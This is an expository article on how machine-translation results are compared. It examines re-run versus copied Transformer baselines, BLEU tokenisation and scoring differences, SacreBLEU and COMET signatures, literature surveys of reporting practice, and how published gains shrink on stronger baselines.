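Every run stopped at the same perplexity, so these results show how fast each set-up reaches a given quality, but not how good it would eventually become. The 0.3-point rise with 16-bit arithmetic is weak evidence of better translations. The reported times are averages over three seeds. If the BLEU scores are too, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. There is also no obvious reason for less precise arithmetic to improve translations. The main benefit of 16-bit arithmetic is that researchers can train for longer on the same budget.

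### Passing the published score

For their final results, Ott and colleagues trained the big model to convergence on 128 GPUs and averaged the last 10 checkpoints. On newstest2014, it scored 29.3 on English-German after 85 minutes of training and 43.2 on English-French after 512 minutes, compared with published 2017 scores of 28.4 and 41.0. They also scored the same translations as detokenised text with a standard script, which gave 28.6 and 41.4. These scores are lower because the script splits text into words differently, so they are not comparable with the 2017 scores.

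The English-German gain of 0.9 points was large by the standards of the time. Ott and colleagues list two modified Transformers that had scored 28.9 and 29.2, and their unmodified Transformer scored higher than both. The gain was also larger than the further 0.5 points they got by adding filtered web text, for a total of about 150 million sentence pairs. The added text raised the English-German score to 29.8 but lowered the English-French score to 42.1.

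The results don't show how much each change to the recipe contributed, because the final runs differ from the original in batch size, learning rate, precision and training length. They also average 10 checkpoints instead of 20 and use different word-piece vocabularies, with 32,000 entries instead of 37,000 for English-German. Ott and colleagues do not report a final score for the original batch size trained to convergence, which would have separated the effect of training length from that of most of the other changes. They also don't say how many seeds they used for the final scores, but with a standard deviation of 0.2 per run, a gap of 0.9 is implausibly large for noise.

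Batch size and learning rate are especially hard to separate because the schedule sets the learning rate by the number of updates. If the final English-German run went at the speed in the table's last row, it took about 26,000 updates. With the doubled peak, its final learning rate would have been about seven times that of the original model after 300,000 updates. By the formula above, the higher rate increases the noise sevenfold and the larger batch reduces it sixteenfold, so the final noise would have been less than half the original's. That could have helped the model settle closer to a good solution, but Ott and colleagues did not test this.

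Longer training is a likely reason for the larger gain on English-French. Vaswani and colleagues trained their big models for 300,000 steps on both language pairs, although English-French had eight times as many sentences, so they used each English-French sentence about an eighth as often. At 25,000 tokens per step, each run processed 7.5 billion tokens. The same speed estimate gives about 10 billion tokens for Ott and colleagues' English-German run and about 60 billion for their English-French run, eight times the original amount.

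### Which published score?

The English-French gain also depends on which version of "Attention Is All You Need" is used as the baseline. In the 2017 conference proceedings, Vaswani and colleagues give 41.0 for the big model in the abstract, the results table and the text. The current online version, last revised in 2023, gives 41.8 in the abstract and the table but still gives 41.0 in the text. Measured against 41.8 instead of 41.0, Ott and colleagues' gain falls from 2.2 to 1.4 points.

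The abstract on the proceedings website gives another pair of scores, 27.5 for English-German and 41.1 for English-French, and describes a model with 165 million parameters. It may come from an earlier draft, since the paper reports 28.4 for English-German with a 213-million-parameter model. Using 27.5 as the baseline would inflate an English-German gain by 0.9 points.

### The Evolved Transformer

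*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched automatically for a better design than the Transformer. The search keeps a population of designs, starting from the Transformer. It repeatedly takes the best design from a random group, changes some of its components at random, trains the result and removes a weak design to make room. To save computation, only designs that beat the population's average get further training.

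In their main search, So and colleagues tried 15,000 designs and used 979 million training steps, enough for about 3,260 full runs. They then fully trained the 20 best designs and kept the one with the lowest perplexity on newstest2013, the development set. This design, the Evolved Transformer, combines attention with wide convolutions in the lower part of each block.

So and colleagues also trained the ordinary Transformer for 300,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell to zero at the end. On the same kind of hardware as the original, the base model scored 27.7 on English-German and the big one 28.8. Both scores are 0.4 above the published ones, even though they did not average checkpoints. The original base model trained for only 100,000 steps, so longer training may explain its improvement. The original big model trained for 300,000 steps, so the big model's gain must come from something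 else, such as the new schedule, the different optimiser (Adafactor) or the batches.

The batch size is unclear. The paper gives about 870,000 tokens, but also says that a single chip could train the base model for 300,000 steps in 10 hours. Together, these figures imply about 7 million tokens per second on one chip, while Ott and colleagues processed 1.8 million per second on 128 GPUs. Their model was over three times as large, but not nearly large enough to explain the difference.

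So and colleagues tried three schedules for lowering the learning rate and chose one for each architecture by its development-set perplexity. The Transformer did best with a modified inverse-square-root schedule, and the Evolved Transformer with a cosine schedule. The fairness of such separate tuning is debatable, but it probably does not explain the Evolved Transformer's lead. In another experiment, they removed the new design's changes one at a time and added each of them to the Transformer, training every model with the schedule that had worked best for the Transformer. Every variant of the Evolved Transformer still had lower perplexity than every variant of the Transformer.

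The controlled gains on English-German, averaged over 10 to 15 runs of each model, are smallest for the largest model:

| Transformer parameters | Transformer BLEU | Evolved Transformer BLEU | Controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 million | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 45.8 million | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61.1 million (base) | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 124.8 million | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210.4 million (big) | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

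If So and colleagues had copied the 2017 scores instead, they could have reported a gain of 0.9 for the base model and 0.6 for the big one. Two thirds of the big model's gain would have come from the recipe. The remaining 0.2 is unlikely to be seed noise, because the standard deviations are only 0.1 and 0.2 and there are many runs. But the Evolved Transformer has about 5% more parameters at this size, which may account for some of that gain.

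Training on more chips improved the base Transformer as much as switching to the Evolved Transformer did. When So and colleagues repeated the comparison on 16 chips, doubling the number of machines that contributed to each update, the base Transformer's English-German score rose from 27.7 to 28.2, which matched the Evolved Transformer's score on the smaller set-up. The Evolved Transformer rose to 28.4, so its lead shrank from 0.5 to 0.2. With six runs of each model and standard deviations of 0.2, the remaining lead could be due to chance.

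On English-French, the base Transformer scored 40.0 in this set-up, compared with its published score of 38.1, and the Evolved Transformer scored 40.6. Measured against the published baseline, the Evolved Transformer's gain would have been 2.5 points, more than four times the controlled gain of 0.6. For the big models, the controlled gain was only 0.1, from 41.2 to 41.3.

The evidence for the new design is stronger on efficiency. With 131 million parameters, it scored 28.9 on English-German and used 45% less computation than the big Transformer, which scored 28.8. This comparison doesn't rely on the 2017 scores, because So and colleagues trained both models themselves.

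### When the re-run scores too low

Re-run baselines can also fall short of the published score. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani, 2018) changed how the Transformer represents word order. The original model adds a vector for each token's absolute position to the input, while the modified version uses the distance between two tokens when calculating attention.

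On English-German, their big model with relative positions scored 29.2. Their re-run of the standard big model scored 27.9, half a point below the published 28.4. They therefore report a gain of 1.3 points, while a comparison with the published score would have given 0.8. Uszkoreit and Vaswani were among the Transformer's inventors, so inexperience with the architecture can't explain the low baseline.

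The gap was larger for the base model, which scored 26.5 instead of the published 27.3, but it is easier to explain. Shaw and colleagues halved the width of the inner feed-forward layer and did not average checkpoints. In the 2017 experiments, the narrower layer alone lowered the score on newstest2013 by 0.4 points. Averaging usually adds a few tenths, so the two changes could account for most of the 0.8-point gap. Noise may have contributed to the big model's gap, because if each run had a standard deviation of 0.2, two runs of the same system would differ by at least 0.5 points about 8% of the time.

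The larger figure, 1.3 points, may be right, because it is the only one that compares two models that the same group trained and scored in the same way. If something in the group's set-up lowered both scores by half a point, 1.3 is the better estimate of what relative positions add. If it mainly hurt the standard model, or that run scored low by chance, the true gain is smaller. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether chance affected the gap, and tuning the baseline would show whether it could reach 28.4.

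Several groups had trained the big Transformer by 2019, so we can see how much the apparent gain from relative positions depends on the baseline:

| Standard big Transformer | English-German | Lead of relative positions (29.2) | English-French | Lead of relative positions (41.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run by Shaw and colleagues | 27.9 | 1.3 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| Published, conference version | 28.4 | 0.8 | 41.0 | 0.5 |
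| Published, current online version | 28.4 | 0.8 | 41.8 | −0.3 |
| So and colleagues, 16 chips | 29.1 | 0.1 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| Ott and colleagues | 29.3 | −0.1 | 43.2 | −1.7 |

The standard model's scores vary by 1.4 points on English-German and 2.2 on English-French, more than the reported gain from relative positions on either language pair. Ott and colleagues' English-German score is unlikely to be due to chance, since So and colleagues came within 0.2 points of it. On English-French, however, So and colleagues' model scored 2.0 points lower than Ott and colleagues', perhaps because of shorter training, though differences in text preparation or scoring could also contribute.

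Only the first row of the table is a controlled comparison. The model with relative positions was trained without Ott and colleagues' recipe, so its negative leads in the last row do not show that relative positions are useless. To find out whether they still help a strong baseline, someone would have to train models with and without them, using large batches, until both stop improving.

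## Copied scores and differences in scoring and data

Copying a baseline's published score saves a training run, but the group that published it may have scored its translations differently or trained on different data. Either difference can change BLEU by more than a typical new method does.

### One translation, several scores

BLEU counts matching runs of tokens, so the score depends on how the text is split into tokens. Researchers label their scores "tokenised" or "detokenised", but BLEU always compares tokenised text, as Post (2018) explains in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*. A score is called tokenised if researchers split the output and the reference with a tool of their choice before running the scoring script, and detokenised if they give the script ordinary text, which it splits by its own fixed rules.

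Some researchers also split German compounds at the hyphen. Suppose the reference is "Der EU-Gipfel in Brüssel endete gestern ohne Einigung." (The EU summit in Brussels ended yesterday without agreement.) The system writes "Ergebnis" (result) instead of "Einigung". If "EU-Gipfel" is one token, the output has nine tokens including the full stop. The precisions for runs of one to four tokens are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and BLEU is 75.1. If "EU", the hyphen and "Gipfel" are separate tokens, there are eleven, the precisions rise to 10/11, 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8, and BLEU is 80.7. The translation has not changed, but it now contains two more tokens that match. (A wrong compound can have the opposite effect by adding tokens that do not match.)

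The Transformer's published English-German scores seem to depend on splitting compounds. In a 2018 exchange about the fairseq toolkit, reproduced by Lightrun, a user had averaged five checkpoints of a base Transformer and got 26.39 instead of the published 27.3. Myle Ott replied that compound splitting was the last step in reproducing the original result, and called it somewhat hacky.

Default tokenisation rules can also split text they were not designed for. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "GERN1*". The standard tokeniser separates the asterisks from the labels, so asterisks in the output match asterisks in the reference. One output scores 25.61 with this tokeniser and 10.18 with tokenisation turned off.

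Lowercasing the output and the reference cannot reduce BLEU if the tokens otherwise stay the same, because it can only add matches. Punctuation normalisation replaces variants such as curly quotation marks with a standard character, which can raise BLEU when the system and the human translator used different variants.

### How far the scores move

Post took one anonymous online system's output for 12 translation directions at WMT 2017 and scored it in several ways. Excluding one deliberately bad method, the gap between the lowest and highest scores in each direction ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 points and averaged about 1.0. Splitting compounds raised the English-German score by 0.3 points. With WMT's own tokenisation, lowercasing raised scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

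No fixed correction can convert scores computed with a user-supplied tokeniser into scores computed with WMT's rules. Switching from a common user-supplied tokeniser to WMT's rules raised the output's score from 31.2 to 33.0 on German-English but lowered it from 33.3 to 32.0 on English-Russian.

Marie and colleagues repeated this kind of test on two entries from WMT 2020, applying the same processing to the output and the reference:

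| Processing before scoring | Japanese-English | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| Lowercased | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation normalised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Tokenised | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenised, punctuation normalised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| The same, with aggressive tokenisation | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The Japanese-English system ranked second among the entries by BLEU, 1.1 points behind a system that scored 26.6. Tokenising the text only for this system would have put it first. The character-based metric chrF changed much less, from 0.536 to 0.541 with the most aggressive processing, though lowercasing raised it to 0.549.

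A group that scores both of its own systems in the same way avoids most of this trouble. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) tested the effect of adding machine-translated text to the English-French training data. On newstest2014, the score rose by 2.7 points in tokenised BLEU, from 42.90 to 45.60, and by 2.8 points in detokenised BLEU, from 41.03 to 43.84. Both systems scored about 1.8 points lower in detokenised BLEU, the same gap that Ott and colleagues found for their English-French model. Comparing the new system's tokenised score with the baseline's detokenised score would give a gain of 4.6 points, while comparing its detokenised score with the baseline's tokenised score would give a gain of 0.9.

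Both scales were in use before the Transformer. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports both because the WMT website used detokenised scores and earlier neural papers used tokenised ones. The best existing English-French system scored 35.8 on one scale and 37.0 on the other.

Post's deliberately bad method replaced rare words with a placeholder in both the output and the reference, which raised the English-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Systems of the time often replaced rare words in their training text, and a researcher could easily do the same to the reference by accident. Post had made a milder mistake of this kind himself, when an early version of his scripts altered the reference and shifted scores by half a point.

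The placeholder mistake later turned up in published work. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Schmidt, Pires and colleagues, 2022) studied models that write all the words of a translation at once to save time. At least one earlier paper had scored its English-German output against a reference in which placeholders replaced the German quotation marks, which inflated its BLEU. When Schmidt and colleagues scored their own and earlier models with processed references, original references and a standard tool, the results differed by up to 1.7 points. Researchers normally removed diacritics from the Romanian source when translating into English, but some papers also removed them from the Romanian reference when translating into Romanian, which makes the task easier.

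### SacreBLEU and its signature

Readers can allow for these differences only if papers describe their scoring. Post tried to work out how seven well-known papers had computed BLEU and could not do so for four, including "Attention Is All You Need", where it was unclear whether the text had been lowercased.

His remedy was SacreBLEU, a scoring program that downloads the standard test sets itself, so researchers don't handle the reference. It takes ordinary detokenised output and applies the same tokenisation as WMT. It also prints a signature, a line of short codes that papers can include.

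In Post's example, "c.mixed" means that the score is case-sensitive, and "tok.13a" means that the program used the WMT tokeniser. Other codes record the language pair, the test set, the number of references, the program's version and the smoothing method, which handles n-gram lengths with no matches.

A system's score depends partly on the number of references, because a translation can match any of them. Adding a second reference raised one English-Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25.

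Even the name of the test set can be ambiguous, because English-German newstest2014 has two versions. For the 2014 evaluation, the WMT organisers removed about a tenth of the text because of errors, which left 2,737 sentences. They then corrected the errors and released a full set of about 3,000. According to Post, many researchers did not know that there were two versions. SacreBLEU calls the full version "wmt14/full", so its signature shows which one a group used.

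Using SacreBLEU doesn't make scores comparable if researchers alter the text before scoring it. Marie and colleagues computed every score in the table above, including the 27.8, by giving SacreBLEU altered outputs and references. The signature also contains no information about training, so scores with identical signatures may come from systems trained on different data.

### How common copying became

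Marie and colleagues measured how often these problems occur. They searched the main computational linguistics conferences for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title and kept the 769 from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two systems. They recorded which automatic metrics each paper used, whether it used SacreBLEU, and whether it included a human evaluation, a significance test or copied scores. For papers with copied scores, they also checked whether all the compared systems used exactly the same preprocessed data for training, development and testing.

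Copying scores was rare before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their results with copied scores, and 38.5% claimed that a method was better after comparing systems that used different data. Of the 218 papers from those two years, 38 (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied at least some scores, did not use SacreBLEU or a significance test, and compared systems that used different data.

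The first two percentages are so close because Marie and colleagues checked the data only in papers that copied scores. If both are shares of all 218 papers, nearly every paper that copied a score compared systems with different data. If 38.5% were instead a share of only the papers that copied scores, it would amount to at most 34 papers, fewer than the 38 that had every problem. But the test was strict, because even a different vocabulary of word pieces counted as different data, and this may matter much less than a different set of sentences.

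The survey counted a paper as copying if it used a copied score in any comparison that supported its conclusion, even if the paper also re-ran its own baseline. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show that 40% of papers had no proper baseline. However, Marie and colleagues counted only papers with evidence of copying, so they would have missed any that copied without saying so.

Readers also usually can't inspect the translations behind a copied score. Marie and colleagues showed how much one bad sentence can affect BLEU by replacing the last sentence of the Japanese-English entry with 10,000 repetitions of a single token. The score fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the repetitions greatly increased the number of tokens without adding matches. Anyone who copied that 18.7 as a baseline would start with an advantage of 6.8 points. They could detect this with a paired significance test, which found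 no significant difference between the two versions, but the test requires the baseline's translations as well as its score.

*Machine Translation Weekly 85* (2021), a researcher's commentary on the survey, suggests that authors imitate the evaluation methods of influential early neural papers. That would fit the timing, since copying scores became more common as neural systems took over.

Marie and colleagues also noticed that papers at the end of the decade tended to use stronger baselines than those at the beginning, when most baselines were plain systems without refinements. This was a general impression, as none of the six annotations measured baseline strength. If it is right, the baselines that researchers trained themselves were improving while comparisons with other papers' scores were becoming less reliable.

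### The same name for different training data

To show how much small differences in the data can matter, Marie and colleagues trained systems on the WMT 2020 data with the same toolkit and settings. They varied the maximum sentence length in the training set, measured in word pieces, and whether they truecased the text, which lowercases words that are capitalized only because they begin a sentence.

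| Longest training sentence | Truecased | English-German | Japanese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | No | 31.5 | 21.1 |
| 120 | Yes | 30.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 | Yes | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| 80 | Yes | 29.8 | 20.0 |
| 60 | Yes | 26.6 | 18.5 |

Reducing the maximum length of training sentences from 100 to 60 lowered scores by 4.2 points on English-German and 2.0 on Japanese-English. Researchers often remove long sentences to save memory, but Marie and colleagues say that papers rarely mention it. The drop probably comes from long test sentences, which a model trained only on short ones translates badly, so it would be smaller on a test set of short sentences.

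The other changes had smaller effects. Truecasing lowered the scores by 0.6 and 0.7. Removing sentences that seemed to be in the wrong language lowered the English-German score by 0.6 and raised the Japanese-English score by 0.3. Seed noise could explain part of differences this small, but not the 4.2-point drop.

The original Transformer may have been trained on newer English-German data than the convolutional models it was compared with. Vaswani and colleagues say they trained on WMT 2014 data. Ott and colleagues, who replicated the set-up, say that the original Transformer used WMT 2016 data, as their own model did, while the older convolutional system in their table used WMT 2014 data. If Ott and colleagues are right, the Transformer's reported lead over convolutional models on English-German includes any effect of the newer data. That effect may be small, because both sets have about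 4.5 million sentence pairs, but it can't be calculated from the published scores.

### The Weighted Transformer

Ahmed, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Weighted Transformer Network for Machine Translation*, claimed one of the first improvements on the Transformer. The original model joins the outputs of its attention heads and passes the result through a feed-forward network. The new version treats each head as a separate branch and adds the branches together with learned weights:

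output = Σᵢ αᵢ FFN(κᵢ headᵢ Wᵢ)

Here FFN is the feed-forward network and Wᵢ is a matrix that the original model also has. The αᵢ and the κᵢ must each sum to one. These weights let the model rely on some heads more than others, and they add only 192 parameters to the big model's 213 million.

| Model and test set | Transformer | Weighted Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English-German, newstest2013 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 0.7 |
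| Base, English-German, newstest2014 | 27.3 | 28.4 | 1.1 |
| Base, English-French, newstest2014 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 0.8 |
| Big, English-German, newstest2013 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 0.8 |
| Big, English-German, newstest2014 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 0.5 |
| Big, English-French, newstest2014 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.4 |

Ahmed and colleagues credit the Transformer's newstest2014 scores to Vaswani and colleagues. The five newstest2013 scores they list for the Transformer also appear to be copied. They say that they trained a baseline, and they plot its loss, but all five scores, including those for models with two, four and eight layers, are identical to the ones Vaswani and colleagues reported. Five new runs would almost certainly have produced at least one different score.

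The known differences in recipe do not all favour the new model. Ahmed and colleagues did not average checkpoints, while the copied newstest2014 scores come from averaged models, so averaging theirs would probably have widened the lead by a few tenths of a point. But they applied dropout to the attention weights, which Vaswani and colleagues do not mention. In the UniDrop experiments, that option and one other together added 0.6 points on a much smaller dataset. The eight-layer comparison uses different general dropout rates, 0.3 for the Weighted Transformer and 0.1 for the original, and the gain there is only 0.1 points.

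Ahmed and colleagues do not name their scoring script, so how the scoring affected the gain is unknown. If they did not split compounds, they may have understated their English-German result. If they lowercased the text and Vaswani and colleagues did not, that difference could account for the whole 0.5-point gain, judging by Post's measurements. Seed noise could also occasionally produce a 0.5-point gap, but it is less likely to explain the full set of results, since all six comparisons in the table favour the new model.

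Ahmed and colleagues report one experiment that needs no outside baseline. They trained a small Weighted Transformer, which scored 24.8, and then replaced its learned weights at test time. Equal weights reduced the score to 23.4 and random weights to 21.1. This shows that the trained network depends on its learned weights, as expected, since the rest of the network had adapted to them. They would have had to train another model with equal weights from the start to find out whether learning the weights helps.

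The paper also claims that the new model trains 15–40% faster, taking 60,000 steps instead of 100,000 for the base model and 250,000 instead of 300,000 for the big one. But Vaswani and colleagues chose to run 300,000 steps, which is not the minimum the Transformer needs. Ott and colleagues' re-implementation matched the original with about a third fewer updates.

A Transformer with weighted branches can reach 28.9, and the change does no obvious harm, but the evidence does not show that the branches caused the 0.5-point gain. Within a year, Ott and colleagues' unmodified Transformer had scored higher on both language pairs, so the weighted version no longer beat the Transformer. The branches might still improve that stronger model, but testing this would require a new pair of training runs, with and without them.

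### The case for copying

Researchers usually defend copying scores on the grounds that re-running every baseline takes too much computation. A big Transformer took days to train in 2017, and a paper may compare its method with five or ten others. If every group had to re-run all of them, many small groups could not publish. Some methods also have no released code, and a group that rebuilds one from its description may leave out an important detail and report an unfairly low score.

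Copying a published score also guards against an under-tuned baseline. A system's inventors know it well and want it to score highly, while a rival has little reason to tune it. For example, when Shaw and colleagues re-ran the big Transformer, it scored half a point below the published result. The published score may therefore be a harder test for a reader who doubts that a re-run baseline was tuned enough.

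These are good reasons to include published scores, but a gain over a published score is still not evidence for the new method. The inventors tuned their system with the knowledge and hardware of the time. If a later system scores lower on the same data with the same scoring, it has not caught up. If it scores higher, readers can't tell whether the old architecture would have done as well with the newer recipe.

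The compute needed to retrain a baseline doesn't excuse mismatched scoring. If the original paper describes its processing, a group that copies a tokenised BLEU score can compute tokenised BLEU for its own output in minutes and report the SacreBLEU score next to it.

Groups that report only SacreBLEU, the standard tool, can put themselves at a disadvantage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) notes that SacreBLEU gives lower scores on average than the tokenised BLEU common in earlier work. This gives groups that want a favourable table a reason to avoid it. The paper uses SacreBLEU anyway, even though its results then cannot be compared directly with most published ones.

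### Reporting since 2020

Marie and colleagues' published figures end in 2020. A later survey, *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024), examined 345 papers from two of the main conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, or 98.8%, the same share as in the earlier survey. Of these 341 papers, 183 referred to SacreBLEU, making it the most common tool, but 122, about a third, left it unclear how they had computed the score. The survey did not count copied scores, so it can't show whether copying declined.

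*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) says that virtually all translation papers used BLEU as their main metric "until recently". But the newer metrics have hidden settings too. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one system's English-German output with two versions of the COMET software and the same underlying model. The old version gave 0.796 and the current one 0.837. On English-Chinese, the old version gave the higher score, 0.911 against 0.862. Multiplied by 100, as many papers report COMET, these differences are 4.1 and 4.9 points, several times the 1.16-point gain from choosing translations with COMET.

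Numerical precision can also distort COMET scores. Storing COMET's parameters as 8-bit numbers raised the average English-Chinese score from 0.842 to 0.881, but the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as human judges fell from 93% to 61%. Using 16 bits instead of 32 made no meaningful difference.

Scores from different COMET models are not comparable, so a paper has to specify which model it used. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that at least 50 of them, or 12%, did not specify the model. They released a tool, sacreCOMET, which generates a signature listing the model, the software versions and the numerical precision.

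## Published methods retested on stronger baselines

Several groups have strengthened a baseline and retested earlier methods on it. Many published gains shrank or disappeared, and a few turned into losses, but some held up. Methods tended to lose their gains when they corrected a weakness that the stronger baseline no longer had.

### Four techniques on a weak and a strong system

Denkowski and Neubig (2017), in *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation*, began with a plain recurrent system of the kind many papers then used as a baseline. It had a single-layer encoder and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words in each language, with a placeholder for every other word. After translation, a script replaced each placeholder with a dictionary translation of the matching source word or, if the dictionary had none, with the source word itself.

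Denkowski and Neubig improved this system in three ways. First, they restarted the optimiser, Adam, during training. Adam adjusts the step size of each parameter separately, and late in training these step sizes can become too small for further progress. They trained until the development perplexity stopped improving, went back to the best point, halved the maximum step size and restarted Adam, then repeated the process once. Second, they replaced whole words with subword units from byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Common words end up as one unit, and rare words as several units that the model has seen elsewhere. Third, they combined three separately trained models in an ensemble.

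Together, these additions raised BLEU by 3.9 to 5.6 points on five language pairs and by more than 5 on three of them. The German-English score rose from 30.2 to 35.8. The ensemble contributed about half of the improvement.

Denkowski and Neubig then retested four published techniques. The first was a form of dropout designed for recurrent networks. The second, lexicon bias, uses a word dictionary learned from the training data to influence the decoder's word choices. The third, pre-translation, runs a phrase-based system first and gives the neural model both that system's output and the source sentence. The fourth, data bootstrapping, extracts short phrase pairs from the training sentences and adds them as training examples. The table shows how many BLEU points each technique added to the weak system, to a single model with restarts and subwords, and to the full ensemble.

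| Technique | English-French: weak | Strong single | Ensemble | Czech-English: weak | Strong single | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lexicon bias | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pre-translation | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Data bootstrapping | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

(They tried pre-translation only with subwords, so its weak system has subwords but no restarts.)

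All four techniques helped the weak system on both language pairs. Denkowski and Neubig emphasise that only data bootstrapping also raised the full ensemble's scores on both, but its 0.1-point gain on English-French is too small to be meaningful. On Czech-English, three of the four techniques still helped the ensemble. Dropout helped it at least as much as it helped the weak system, probably because the Czech-English training set had only 114,000 sentence pairs, about half of English-French's 220,000.

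Many of the changes in the table are small enough to be noise. The single-model scores are averages of three runs, but each ensemble score comes from one ensemble. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per run, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.16, and training sets this small may produce more variation. All four techniques are also compared with the same baseline, so an English-French baseline ensemble that scored high by chance would make all four look worse. The 0.7-point loss from pre-translation is the reversal that is hardest to dismiss as noise.

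### When gains add up

Let S₀ be the baseline's score, S₁ and S₂ its scores with one or the other of two improvements, and S₁₂ its score with both. Their interaction is

I = S₁₂ − S₁ − S₂ + S₀

If I is zero, the two gains add up. If it is negative, they overlap, and if it is positive, each improvement makes the other more useful.

Two methods add less together than the sum of their separate gains when they correct the same errors. Suppose a baseline loses 2.0 BLEU points to mistranslated rare words. Subwords correct 75% of these errors and gain 1.5 points, while a dictionary method corrects 60% and gains 1.2. If the two methods correct errors independently, together they correct 90% and gain 1.8 points, so the dictionary method adds only 0.3 to a system that already uses subwords. A regularisation method that recovers a separate 1.0-point loss from overfitting would still add the full 1.0.

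Lexicon bias, which uses a dictionary to suggest translations, raised a weak English-French system from 33.2 to 33.8. A stronger system with restarts and subwords scored 34.8 with or without it. The gain therefore fell from 0.6 points to zero, an interaction of −0.6. Denkowski and Neubig explain that a dictionary's suggestions help a poorly trained network, but a well-trained one has already learned those translations and may have to overcome bad suggestions. Better training may account for the lost gain as much as better handling of rare words does. On Czech-English, lexicon bias still added 0.4 points to a system with subwords alone, but it lowered the score of a system with restarts alone by 0.4 points.

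Pre-translation seems to have interfered with the ensemble instead. An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, and pre-translation gives all of them the same suggestions. On English-French, ensembling added 2.5 points to the ordinary system but only 1.7 to the one with pre-translation. On Czech-English, the gains were 2.5 and 2.0. Data bootstrapping changes only the training data, so the models can still develop differently. With bootstrapping, ensembling added 2.2 points on English-French and 2.6 on Czech-English.

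Some improvements reinforce each other. On English-French, subwords alone added 0.5 points to the weak system and restarts alone added 0.4, but the two together added 1.6. On Czech-English, the two together added 2.8 points, almost exactly the sum of their separate gains of 1.9 and 0.8. A weak baseline can therefore also hide the value of a method that works only in a well-trained system.

A whole model family can appear better because it has an effect similar to standard regularization, as with the context encoders that acted like dropout. Diffusion language models, which start from noise or masked text and fill in many words at a time over several rounds, appeared to learn more than ordinary language models from repeated passes over limited data. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces this advantage mainly to the random removal of tokens during training.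 Ordinary models trained with dropout and weight decay matched or outperformed the diffusion models.

### Recurrent networks with the Transformer's techniques

The Transformer arrived with new training techniques, so its early lead over recurrent networks reflected both the architecture and the techniques. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two effects by giving a recurrent network the newer techniques. They started from GNMT, Google's 2016 recurrent system, and called the result RNMT+. It uses layer normalisation, which rescales activations to keep training stable, and label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability for words other than the reference. It also uses multi-head attention, learning-rate warm-up and synchronous training, in which all GPUs combine their gradients before each update.

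| Model | English-French | English-German |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, published score | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Convolutional model | 39.49 | 25.01 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 |

The big Transformer scored 1.8 points higher than GNMT on English-French and 3.3 points higher on English-German. RNMT+ outscored the big Transformer by 0.3 points on English-French and 0.6 on English-German.

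The recipe may explain only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues copied GNMT's scores from the 2016 paper instead of retraining it. RNMT+ also has a different architecture. All six of its encoder layers read the sentence in both directions, while GNMT has one such layer followed by seven that read it in one direction. Multi-head attention is also an architectural change, though it can be used in recurrent networks.

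The comparison between RNMT+ and the Transformer is better controlled. Chen and colleagues trained both models in the same framework on the same processed data, without checkpoint averaging. They evaluated each model every 30 minutes, used development scores to choose 21 consecutive evaluations, and reported the mean test score over those evaluations, so a single lucky checkpoint could have little effect.

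"The Best of Both Worlds" removed techniques one at a time from the finished English-French models. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 BLEU points and the Transformer 0.2. Without multi-head attention, they lost 0.6 and 0.9. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ lost 1.3 points and the Transformer failed to train. Neither model could train without layer normalisation. For RNMT+, the losses from removing label smoothing and synchronous training add up to almost its whole 2.05-point lead over GNMT, but this sum does not measure how much of the lead came from the training recipe. When techniques reinforce each other, removing one lowers the score by more than that technique contributes separately.

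Chen and colleagues also paired each model's encoder with the other's decoder. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.1 on English-French, while a recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder scored 39.9. The recurrent decoder was better with either encoder, by 0.4 and 1.1 points. The architecture therefore still mattered under the newer recipe, although the old ranking of recurrent networks and Transformers did not hold.

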